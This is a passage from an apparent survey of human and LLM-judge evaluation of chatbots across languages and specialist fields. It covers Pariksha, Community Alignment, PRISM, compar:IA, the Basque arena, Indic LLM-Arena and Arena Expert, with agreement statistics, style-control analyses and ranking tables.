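Pariksha's many judgements all concern the same 200 prompts. The margins of error on its leaderboards come from resampling the comparisons, so they don't measure how much the rankings would change with different prompts.

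### Agreement among people and with the judge

The next table gives Fleiss' kappa by type of question and format.

| Prompts | Comparisons: people with each other | Comparisons: judge with people | Direct ratings: people with each other | Direct ratings: judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

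Watts and colleagues found that, in comparisons, GPT-4 matched the combined verdict of three people 69% of the time, while individual people matched each other 70% of the time. This overstates how close GPT-4 comes to a human rater, because a combined verdict is less noisy than one person's. A fourth person would probably have matched the combined verdict more than 70% of the time.

Agreement was lower on cultural questions, both among people and between people and the judge, but the judge's agreement with people dropped more. In direct ratings, it fell from 0.37 on other questions to 0.24 on cultural ones, while agreement among people barely changed.

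In all ten languages except Hindi and Kannada, people agreed with each other on comparisons more than the judge agreed with them. The judge agreed with people least in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi on comparisons, and in Bengali and Odia on direct ratings.

The first two columns of the next table show how closely the judge's leaderboards matched people's, measured by Kendall's tau. The last two show GPT-3.5 Turbo's average direct rating out of 5.

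| Language | Tau, comparisons | Tau, direct ratings | GPT-3.5 Turbo, people | GPT-3.5 Turbo, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.66 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 4.80 |
| Gujarati | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 4.65 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.67 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Kannada | 0.76 | 0.55 | 2.40 | 4.85 |
| Malayalam | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 4.15 |
| Marathi | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.40 | 4.70 |
| Odia | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 4.60 |
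| Punjabi | 0.69 | 0.54 | 2.55 | 4.55 |
| Tamil | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 3.80 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.91 | 2.65 | 4.05 |

Marathi has one of the highest tau values for comparisons even though the judge often disagreed with people about individual Marathi answers. This is possible because a leaderboard averages over many comparisons, and some models, such as Llama-2 7B, were so weak that almost any judge would rate their Marathi below GPT-4o's.

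The Bengali tau of 0.66 doesn't show how much people and the judge disagreed about the order of the best models. They agreed on which five of the 15 models were best, so they ranked all 50 pairs of a top-five model and a weaker one the same way. But they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs within the top five. The judge ranked SamwaadLLM first and Llama-3 70B fifth, while people ranked them fifth and second. Some of those scores were too close to separate, but the judge would have been little help in choosing the best model for Bengali speakers.

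### Where the judge went wrong

The largest errors were in the direct ratings. Human raters gave all 20 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Odia answers a zero, while the judge gave them an average of 4.60. Human ratings of this model ranged from 0 in Odia to 4.50 in Hindi, but the judge's stayed between 3.80 and 4.85. The prompts and raters differed between languages, so the human scores aren't strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. A developer relying on the judge would have thought the model was nearly as good in Odia as in Hindi.

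The judge also gave so many perfect scores that its ratings couldn't separate good models. Averaged over the ten languages, it scored GPT-4 at 4.96 and Llama-3 70B at 5.00, while people scored them at 2.87 and 4.31.

In comparisons, the judge chose fewer ties than people did. When people found made-up content in both answers, the judge still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Watts and colleagues looked at some of these cases and found that a confident falsehood could mislead the judge, which also missed grammatical mistakes.

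The evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own answers is weaker. On average, it ranked 1.4 places higher when it was the judge than when people judged, the largest rise among the 11 models compared. But Gemma 7B, a Google model, rose by 1.3 places, so something other than self-preference can produce a gain of that size. People were biased too, favouring longer answers slightly more than the judge did.

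Pariksha's rankings are now only of historical interest because the study did not include the newer models of 2026. In 2024, GPT-4o usually came first, followed by Llama-3 70B. Most models tuned for Indian languages ranked in the middle, above the small open models they started from. A newer model might also be a better judge than GPT-4 was.

### Community Alignment: differences within and between countries

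Pariksha measured how good answers were, while *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, studies how people's tastes differ when several answers are acceptable. It includes a survey of the general public and a separate dataset from paid annotators.

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each. Professional translators produced the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions.

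Most prompts tested one of two contrasts that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from surveys of values around the world. The first is between traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, and secular ones. The second is between emphasizing economic and physical security and emphasizing self-expression. Two of the four answers took opposite sides, one was balanced, and the last was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

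People's choices varied widely within every country, but the overall patterns were similar across countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that everyday requests don't bring out national differences the way questions about God or abortion do. They also tested 21 models on the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

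Part of the variation within countries is probably noise. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two contrasts, so only five or six choices remained, or roughly three per contrast. Averages of three choices would vary a lot from person to person even if everyone chose at random.

Leaving out the default answer also hides a difference between countries.

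| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice would give 25%. Indians may have liked the default answer less than Americans did, the answer may have lost more quality in translation, or more Indian respondents may have clicked without reading. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But the default answer was more popular than the 41% figure suggests, since respondents in three countries chose it about half the time or more.

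Other research has found clear differences between countries when people answer questions about their values directly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running international survey of people's views on family, religion and politics. From one person's answers, a simple statistical model could identify which of five countries that person came from 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This is compatible with the Community Alignment survey, because the two studies covered mostly different countries and many small differences can add up to a reliable guess about where someone lives. The result also doesn't show that people from those countries would disagree about a cover letter.

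*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) also found a modest effect of culture. Readers chose between morals written for the same story or a different one, by people from their own culture or another. Whether the moral fitted the story mattered more than whether its writer shared the reader's culture.

### Getting answers that differ enough to compare

Raters can only express a preference if the answers differ in ways that matter to them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer is secular, raters can't express this difference, no matter how many countries they come from.

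Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. When the team did this with the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers were versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" Across the survey prompts, only 15% of such sets of four contained an answer that reflected traditional values. If each answer has the same chance p of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of four is

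1 − (1 − p)^4

so 15% corresponds to a p of about 4%. Getting a traditional answer in 60% of sets would take about 23 independent answers per set.

The team achieved this with four answers by asking the model to write them all at once and have them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now wrote one answer agreeing to chat, another offering to talk through the postponed task, and a third suggesting just five minutes of work on it.

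The more varied answers also made preferences easier to learn. In one experiment, the team tried to train a small Llama model to favour traditional values. On those values, it beat the original model 49% of the time after training on one model's independent answers, 56% with answers from 21 models, and 81% with the varied set. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that the varied set contains a clearer signal, but not that people would like the resulting model.

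The Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Annotators chose among four answers to each prompt, starting with prompts from the team and then writing their own. They explained 44% of their choices in writing. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much people disagree. The dataset is useful for training and testing judges, but it can't be used to rank chatbots because all the answers come from one Llama model.

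### Diverse voters and diverse languages

PRISM ranked models, and its participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of the Americans in the study.

PRISM is less international than its list of 75 countries suggests. Agarwal and colleagues note that over 65% of participants were white and over 40% came from the United States and Britain. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to show that people in different regions prefer different models in English, but not to find out which model writes best in a language such as Swahili.

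The next table compares the datasets by the language of the text and the people whose preferences they record.

| Dataset | Language of the text | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | 23 languages | Mostly the labels of the English original |
| PRISM | 99% English | English speakers born in 75 countries |
| Community Alignment | Five languages, 34% English | English-reading annotators in five countries |
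| Pariksha | Ten Indian languages | Native speakers in India |

An evaluation meant for Hindi speakers needs Hindi-speaking voters, because translating a prompt into Hindi doesn't add their opinions. It also needs Hindi text, because people recruited in India don't test a model's Hindi if they write in English. Community Alignment and Pariksha have both, but language and population change together in each, as they do on Arena.

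The YouGov survey came close to separating the two. Half of the Indian respondents read the prompts in Hindi, and the other half read the same prompts in English. But respondents chose their language, and those who chose English probably also differ in education and region. Randomly assigning bilingual people to a language would fix this, although the results would apply only to bilingual people.

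### Who joins a paid panel

Community Alignment shows how hard it is to recruit a representative panel even with a large budget. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Even at the lowest rate, wages would total more than $200,000 if each comparison took only two minutes. The aim was to match the people who use AI in each country, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had completed education beyond secondary school.

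Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English because the instructions were in English and the vendor wanted explanations in English so its staff could check them. The Hindi data therefore leaves out people who speak no English, who have the most to gain from a chatbot that works well in Hindi. Zhang, Milli and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education.

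Some countries may have very few raters to recruit. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to check their results, but Prolific didn't have enough participants in either.

Karya reaches people these panels miss, and most of the raters who gave feedback had never worked with chatbot answers. But Watts and colleagues recorded no personal details beyond native language, so we can't check how many raters came from rural areas or whether they judged differently from people in cities.

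Researchers can avoid recruiting raters by generating preferences from existing surveys. Agarwal and colleagues had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. This reaches people who would never join Prolific, but nobody surveyed saw the chatbot answers they supposedly preferred. The pairs are also all in English, so they can't show which answers read well in other languages.

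### What raters judge and how the task is framed

Paid raters often judge answers to questions they wouldn't have asked. Someone who has never had a credit card can say which explanation of credit cards is clearer, but may not know whether it would help at the bank. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their survey respondents might have used different criteria for prompts they had written themselves.

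The choice of prompts can also hide differences between countries. For Community Alignment, a Llama model wrote the 1,146 prompts that the team supplied, and it was told to avoid subjects including health, politics and human rights. These are among the subjects on which we would most expect people in different countries to disagree. Annotators could raise them later in their own prompts, but they were told to discuss something important to them or their values, which made those prompts less like everyday use. PRISM gave similar instructions for some of its conversations. Public voting sites such as Indic LLM-Arena take prompts from their visitors instead, but have less control over who votes.

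Budget also limits the number of prompts. Pariksha compared every pair of models on every prompt, so Watts and colleagues concluded that hundreds of prompts would be unmanageable. They plan to make fewer comparisons per prompt. With two comparisons each, the 2,002 Tamil comparisons could have covered about 1,000 prompts. This would have revealed less about any single prompt but much more about how the models handle Tamil in general.

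Raters' answers also depend on whether they speak for themselves or for their country. Community Alignment asked annotators to rely only on their own opinions, while Agarwal and colleagues asked which answer was more typical of values in the rater's country. A Brazilian atheist might choose the secular answer in the first case and the religious one in the second. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) collected both kinds of answer from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore so that researchers can compare them.

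The set-up of a study may also affect how much raters reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Community Alignment paper, used the same automatic grader on three sets of human preferences to measure how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did. Excluding pairs whose answers agreed equally, the figure was 59% in both Chatbot Arena and a set of judgements by Anthropic's crowdworkers, but 52% in Community Alignment. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Arena's voters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts, answers and instructions, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

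## Public voting sites for one country or language: compar:IA, the Basque arena and Indic LLM-Arena

Paid raters usually judge prompts that somebody else wrote, whereas visitors to a public voting site ask their own questions. A site aimed at one country or language can collect these questions without the mostly English traffic that Arena gets. Such sites have been launched in France, the Basque Country and India. The French site, compar:IA, is the largest and best documented of the three. The Basque arena ran for two weeks and asked voters two questions instead of one. Indic LLM-Arena accepts the mixed and transliterated language that many Indians type.

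### From prompt to open data on compar:IA

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's directorate for digital affairs, opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024. Its first version reused code from Chatbot Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a process much like Arena's in *compar:IA*. Visitors first tick a box to agree that their data can be reused. The site suggests some prompts, but fewer than 6% of queries use them. Visitors can continue the conversation with both models, and can react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation. The site then shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each one used.

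Voters don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part. But it also means the site has no data on their ages, jobs or regions, and researchers can't tell which votes came from the same person.

Visitors sometimes type personal details, so a language model checks every conversation before release. If it finds any, the team drops the whole conversation and its votes rather than masking the details. This removes about 5% of conversations, probably not at random, since someone asking for help with a CV or medical letter is more likely to include personal details than someone asking about photosynthesis.

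Anyone can use the remaining data for free under the French government's open licence. The main restriction is that developers may analyse proprietary models' answers but may not train on them.

By 7 February 2026 compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 judgements, with about 89% of the data in French and 9% in English. The 250,000 includes both votes on conversations and reactions to single messages. An earlier release, the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*, counted these separately, with about 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions. Later totals are lower, evidently because the counting rules differ. The ministry's counter stood at 226,277 in June 2026, and the ministry puts the current open dataset at about 208,000 preferences.

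The most useful total for ranking models is smaller still, at 137,293 votes on 116 models, or an average of about 2,370 votes per model. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) reached it in *What Wins a Vote?* by keeping only French conversations with a clear winner and counting each conversation once. Arena's French board had about 585 votes per model in December 2025, so compar:IA's margins of error should be roughly half as wide as Arena's if both sites spread their votes evenly across models.

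### Schools, topics and other countries

Schools and universities use compar:IA widely. Pix, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. The compar:IA team also supplies material for workshops called Les Duels de l'IA, in which groups compare and discuss the models' answers. More than 1,400 people had registered as possible workshop facilitators.

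This probably affects what people ask. Science and technology account for 17.7% of the topic labels, education for 14.3%, and law and health for a little over 3% each. Coding seems much less common than on Arena, where about a third of the votes concern software and IT. Using French keywords, Zilinskas and colleagues classed 7% of the votes as coding and 33% as requests for an explanation. Their keywords are crude and left about a third of the prompts unclassified, so the share of coding may be higher.

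School use could also change the ranking quickly. If one in ten of the expected students voted once, they would add 150,000 votes, more than all the French votes in the 2026 analysis. This had not happened by late July 2026, when the site's ranking page showed about 242,000 reactions. If it does happen, nobody will be able to separate the students' votes from the rest.

Termignon and colleagues think visitors hold back questions about their work because the team may publish any prompt. They also suspect that the site's emphasis on French encourages people to ask about French culture more than they would in everyday use.

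In November 2025 the team began adapting the site for other countries, starting with Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Compar:IA* (2025) lists interfaces in Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian. The team aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language. The French site had received only 1,240 prompts in Danish by February 2026.

Whether tens of thousands of votes are enough depends on how many models they cover. With 100 models, 20,000 Danish votes would give each model 400, about as many as the leader of Arena's French board had when its margin of error was ±33 points. With 20 models, each would have 2,000 votes and a margin of about ±14. A small country can therefore get a usable ranking by testing fewer models, but it then has to decide which to leave out.

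### What goes with winning a vote

Voters may prefer an answer for what it says or for how it looks. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the length, formatting and wording of every answer in their data, counting only the text visible when the person voted. They had to reconstruct that text because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

They then added these measurements to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control that Arena had introduced in 2024. The probability that A beats B becomes

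P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + γ1Δ1 + γ2Δ2 + …)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so without the γ terms this is the usual formula. Each Δ is the difference, in standard deviations, between the answers on one feature, such as how much more bold text A uses. The regression estimates each feature's weight, γ, from the votes. The adjusted ranking sorts the models by β alone.

The formatting regression gives a γ of about 0.174 for bold text, so one standard deviation more bold text multiplies the odds of winning by 1.19. If A and B are equally strong but A's answer has that much more bold text, A should win 54.3% of the time. Those extra wins would be worth about 30 points to A in the raw ranking, but not in the adjusted ranking, which controls for bold text.

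The next table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when each feature increases by one standard deviation. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, which hardly depends on the answer's length.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With formatting, length and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
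| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features overlap. Long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, so the figure for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. The figure for lists in the last column is too small to distinguish from chance. Bold text and vocabulary variety hold up best, but a varied vocabulary may partly reflect more specific information in the answer.

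None of this predicts individual votes very well. A regression using both models' identities and the formatting of their answers predicted the winner correctly 63.5% of the time. Adding length and wording raised that to 64.2%, even though Zilinskas and colleagues tested the regression on the same votes they had used to fit it.

Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. In votes cast after a single prompt, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% after several prompts. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each model. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the people and questions in the two groups also differ. Since 89% of the votes came after one prompt, the ranking mostly reflects how people judged each model's first response.

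### How style control changes the French ranking

A 30-point difference matters a great deal in a crowded ranking. The table shows where some models ranked on compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, with and without style control.

| Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
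| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Medium 3.1, a model from the French company Mistral, came first in the site's original ranking in November 2025, according to the French AI school aivancity. Voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, so how the model presents its answers is a better explanation than national loyalty, at least for the part of its lead that style control removes.

Zilinskas and colleagues found smaller but still large changes in the research data. Controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th and Mistral Medium 3.1 from 2nd to 15th. Controlling for length and wording as well raised GPT-5.3 by 43 places in total, and 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. Much of GPT-5.3's rise therefore seems to come from adjusting for its shorter answers. The overall order changed less than these examples suggest, with a correlation of 0.93 between the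 models' scores before and after the full adjustment.

It is hard to say which ranking is better, because the votes don't show whether style swayed voters or made the answers more useful. If voters are just impressed by bold text, style control removes a bias. But bold text can also make a recipe easier to follow, and a long answer may be more complete. In those cases, style control takes away credit for a better answer.

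Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. Controlling for formatting slightly weakened the agreement on all seven, but every difference was within the margin of error. On the broadest index, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The result is awkward for compar:IA, where Zilinskas works, because the site has style control on by default. It isn't decisive, because a test of graduate-level science doesn't measure whether an answer reads well in French, and the index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 3.1.

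Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right to me. Which one to use depends on the product. For example, someone building a telephone assistant should give more weight to the adjusted ranking because callers won't see the bold text. The site could measure how much of the effect is bias by randomly showing visitors the same answer either with or without formatting.

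We compared the raw rankings from compar:IA and Arena to see how much a separate French site adds. Their correlation was 0.79 across the 49 models the two sites shared in July 2026. The sites mostly agree on which models people like, but many models still differ by several places. Arena's French board was no closer to compar:IA than its overall board was, perhaps because the French board has so few votes.

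Some of the remaining difference may come from how the sites run the models. compar:IA originally ran open models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers add before a user's message), while proprietary models usually came with one. Some providers may also have served compressed versions of models without saying so. The compar:IA team has since made its system prompts more consistent, but votes from before the change remain in the data.

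### Two questions about every Basque answer

French voters can usually assume that both answers will be well written, but a model may give a correct answer in poor Basque. A single vote can't separate content from language quality, so Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, asked voters which answer had better content and which had better Basque. Voters could choose a tie on either question.

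The arena compared 21 chatbots. Eighteen were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the team had trained in different ways to find out how best to teach a model Basque. The other three were the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

About 1,680 people took part over 14 days and gave 12,890 preferences, about 7.7 each. Anyone aged 14 or over who spoke Basque could join, but they had to register and report their education and level of Basque. Most participants had a university degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level.

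Participants earned entries in a prize draw by being active. The draw brought in more votes, but also people who voted carelessly to improve their chances. The organizers looked for them with automatic rules and manual checks, and banned those they found. Registration must have made this easier than it would be on compar:IA, although compar:IA offers no prizes and so gives people less reason to cheat.

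The table shows scores for five of the chatbots. Most margins of error are 10 to 20 points, at a 90% confidence level.

| Model | Overall | Content | Quality of Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 |
| The team's 70-billion-parameter model | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 |
| The team's best 8-billion-parameter model | 1050 | 1047 | 1038 |
| Original Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 722 | 766 | 783 |

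GPT-4o beat the team's largest model by 47 points overall, but that score alone doesn't show why. In the separate scores, voters rated the two models' Basque about equally but put GPT-4o 56 points ahead on content. More training on Basque text probably wouldn't close that gap, and Sainz and colleagues suggest starting from a stronger model instead.

The second question also showed a difference between training methods. Besides ordinary Basque text, most of the team's models learned from examples of instructions and answers, either in English or machine-translated into Basque. In three pairs of models that differed only in the language of these examples, the model trained on the translated examples scored 23 to 32 points lower for the quality of its Basque, but only 5 to 19 points lower for content. These models may have picked up translationese from the examples. In a fourth pair, which started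 from a version of Llama already trained to chat, the quality of the Basque was almost the same, so this problem may be avoidable.

### When content and language conflict

Suppose someone asks in Basque how to make a potato omelette. One answer has the right recipe but several grammatical mistakes, while the other is in elegant Basque but leaves out the eggs. A voter would probably choose the first for content and the second for language. When the two choices conflicted, the voter answered a third question about overall quality, which decided the winner.

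Sainz and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether content or language usually decided the vote. The overall ranking follows content more closely than language. No model's rank for content is more than one place from its overall rank, but one model is 12th overall and 8th for its Basque. This could be because voters put content first when the two conflicted, or because they often called the language a tie, which would leave content to decide most votes. The team has released the preferences, so other researchers could count the conflicts to find out.

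Anyone adding a language could use the same method, which takes one extra click per comparison, or two when the answers conflict. It is most useful where some models still write the language badly, because if every good model wrote it well, most answers to the second question would be ties.

Sainz and colleagues also compared the votes with automatic tests. Average scores on Basque tests had a correlation above 0.8 with the arena ranking. English tests had a weaker correlation that could be due to chance, and Spanish tests had none. Most of the chatbots were variants of one model, so English scores may still be useful for comparing very different models. Voters ranked GPT-4o first and Claude second, but Claude scored higher on all nine of the Basque tests that both took.

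### Indic LLM-Arena

India is harder to cover than France or the Basque Country because people there use many languages and often mix them. AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, launched a voting site for these languages in November 2025. *Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025) gives an example of what a user might type: "Bhai, woh naya restaurant ka review accha hai kya?" The sentence asks whether a new restaurant has good reviews. It is Hindi mixed with English words, written in Latin letters instead of the usual Devanagari script. Tests made from clean, translated text leave out prompts like this.

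Visitors to Indic LLM-Arena can write in any Indian language or mixture of languages, and can use Latin letters. Khan also says the site supports voice, but lists voice interactions under a later phase. The first version may only transcribe speech, which would test how models handle the words but not how well they understand an accent. Otherwise the site works like Arena.

The site aims to test whether models understand how Indians write and speak, and whether their answers suit the local context. For a housewarming present, for instance, Khan expects a good model to suggest sweets or a figure of the god Ganesha rather than the bottle of wine that might be usual in the West. The site also aims to test safety, including harms that Western tests tend to miss, such as caste stereotypes and false rumours that set religious communities against each other.

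One vote per comparison is a poor way to measure language, context and safety together. If an answer in fluent Tamil loses to a clumsier one with better local advice, the vote doesn't show that the loser had better Tamil. Separate questions, as in the Basque arena, would help with language and context. Safety is more difficult because the person who judges an answer is the one who asked for it. Someone who wants a caste joke may well vote for the model that writes it, and the people the joke insults don't get a vote. A panel that includes people from the affected groups would test safety better.

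AI4Bharat said it would publish a leaderboard once it had enough votes to reduce the uncertainty, and then rankings for separate languages. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published a ranking or a vote count, so there is no evidence yet about which models do best on the site or whether their order would differ from Arena's.

Indic LLM-Arena could need a very large number of votes. The Basque arena used nearly 13,000 to rank 21 models in one language. Doing the same for each of India's 22 officially recognized languages would take about 284,000 votes, more than compar:IA's most recent totals, and ranking models on the common mixtures of those languages with English would take more. Pariksha used far fewer votes per language by assigning comparisons to its raters. A public site can't do that, so it will probably have plenty of Hindi votes long before it has enough in Odia.

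### Who pays and whose models compete

Google Cloud gives Indic LLM-Arena cloud credits, according to IANS's *Google Cloud powers IIT Madras’ Indic Arena*. The same announcement promoted Google's Gemini models to Indian businesses, and these models are obvious candidates for the arena's ranking. NE Herald, citing Google's blog, reported that AI4Bharat would run the site independently.

Voters won't know which answer comes from Gemini, so this support can't sway them directly. But the organizers decide which models to include, how often each one appears and when to publish a ranking, and any of these choices could help a sponsor. AI4Bharat has promised to release its anonymized data and code, which would let outsiders check at least some of these choices.

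The teams behind the other two sites have their own interests. The Basque team compared its own models with two commercial ones, though it published the preferences and reported that GPT-4o won. compar:IA at first relied on computing credits from Google, Microsoft and others. It now pays for its own computing, which Termignon and colleagues say makes it less dependent on donated credits.

### Real questions from people who chose to come

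Volunteers give these sites a wider variety of real questions than a paid study could easily collect. Pariksha had 200 prompts, while compar:IA has hundreds of thousands. The person voting also knows what they wanted from the answer. However, these aren't quite everyday questions, because people who visit a comparison site may type something short to test the models instead of bringing a task they need to finish.

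The volunteers who vote on compar:IA are self-selected, so they aren't a representative sample. People interested in AI are more likely to visit the site, and publicity through schools and universities brings in more people like them. As with Arena's language mix, more votes from the same kinds of people won't fix this.

When a site knows who voted, reweighting can partly correct for voters who don't represent chatbot users. In an invented example, students cast 60% of the votes but make up 20% of the people who use chatbots. Model A beats model B in 60% of the students' comparisons and 40% of everyone else's. Model A therefore wins 52% of the comparisons before reweighting and 44% after.

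| | Students' share | Others' share | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as collected | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Weighted to match chatbot users | 20% | 80% | 44% |

Model A leads in the raw votes but loses after weighting. compar:IA can't weight its votes this way because it doesn't ask voters about themselves, although it may add optional questions. The Basque team could weight theirs by education and language level.

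Weighting also has limits, because it assumes that voters resemble the rest of their group. If only a few participants left school at 16, counting each of them several times makes the result noisier, and those few may be keener on technology than others who left school at that age. A site also collects no votes from people who can't use it or have never heard of it. Reaching them requires the kind of recruitment Karya does.

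## Specialist work: Arena Expert, SciArena and GDPval

Specialist fields are harder to separate out than languages, because the text of a prompt shows whether the user writes French but not whether the user is a lawyer. Arena picks out the prompts that look expert from its ordinary traffic and ranks models on those. SciArena recruits researchers to vote, much as the clinicians' arenas recruit doctors. GDPval has professionals write tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compare the results.

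### How Arena selects expert prompts

Arena added its expert leaderboard in November 2025. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the language model DeepSeek V3 checks each prompt, without the answers, for the reasoning or knowledge of someone who works in the field. About 5.5% of prompts pass.

Arena Hard, an older category, covers prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and real-world applicability. About a third of all prompts qualify, as do roughly 70% of expert prompts. The other expert prompts tend to be advanced but not technical. One describes a railway incident in which a track team reported "Clear on Main" while still occupying the main line, and asks what communication problems and biases could have contributed. A request for Python code that calculates the start and end of a three-month period is hard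 but not expert.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts all prompts into 23 fields adapted from the US government's list of occupations. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none. Eight of the largest fields have their own leaderboards: software, writing, science, entertainment and media, business, mathematics, law and government, and medicine. Software accounts for about 28% of all prompts, writing for 25% and science for 17%. Among expert prompts, software is still first but mathematics moves up to second.

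### How rankings change on expert prompts

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert scores of 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. The table shows the differences for some of these models. "Thinking" versions work through a problem before they answer.

| Model | Expert score minus general score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | +57 |
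| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | +52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +9 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o, different versions | −29 to −39 |

Scores on different boards don't share a scale, so only the gaps between models on the same board matter. Grok 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts but trailed it by 105 on expert ones. Opus's expected win rate against Grok rises from 49% to 65%, a much bigger change than among the leading models on the Russian board.

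Thinking models gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. Google's open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70 points. But a later Gemma model ranked higher in Russian than overall, so a model family can evidently do well in a particular language and badly on expert prompts.

The most extreme changes are probably exaggerated. LMArena gives no margins of error for them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a margin of ±36 points on the expert board in November, when it was still fairly new. The largest gain among 139 models is also likely to be partly due to chance.

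Expert prompts separate the leading models better. The top 30 models spanned 84 points on the expert board. When LMArena drew random samples with the same number of votes, the span was 66 points for hard prompts and 56 for all prompts. Matching the sample sizes matters because noise alone spreads scores out. The wider span means that voters favour the higher-ranked models more consistently on expert prompts, but it doesn't show that their judgments are correct.

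On the occupational boards, Claude models did best in software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in writing and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine. When LMArena recalculated the overall ranking with equal weight for each of the eight fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, but its 5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 Thinking was within the margin of error.

### When the classifier changes

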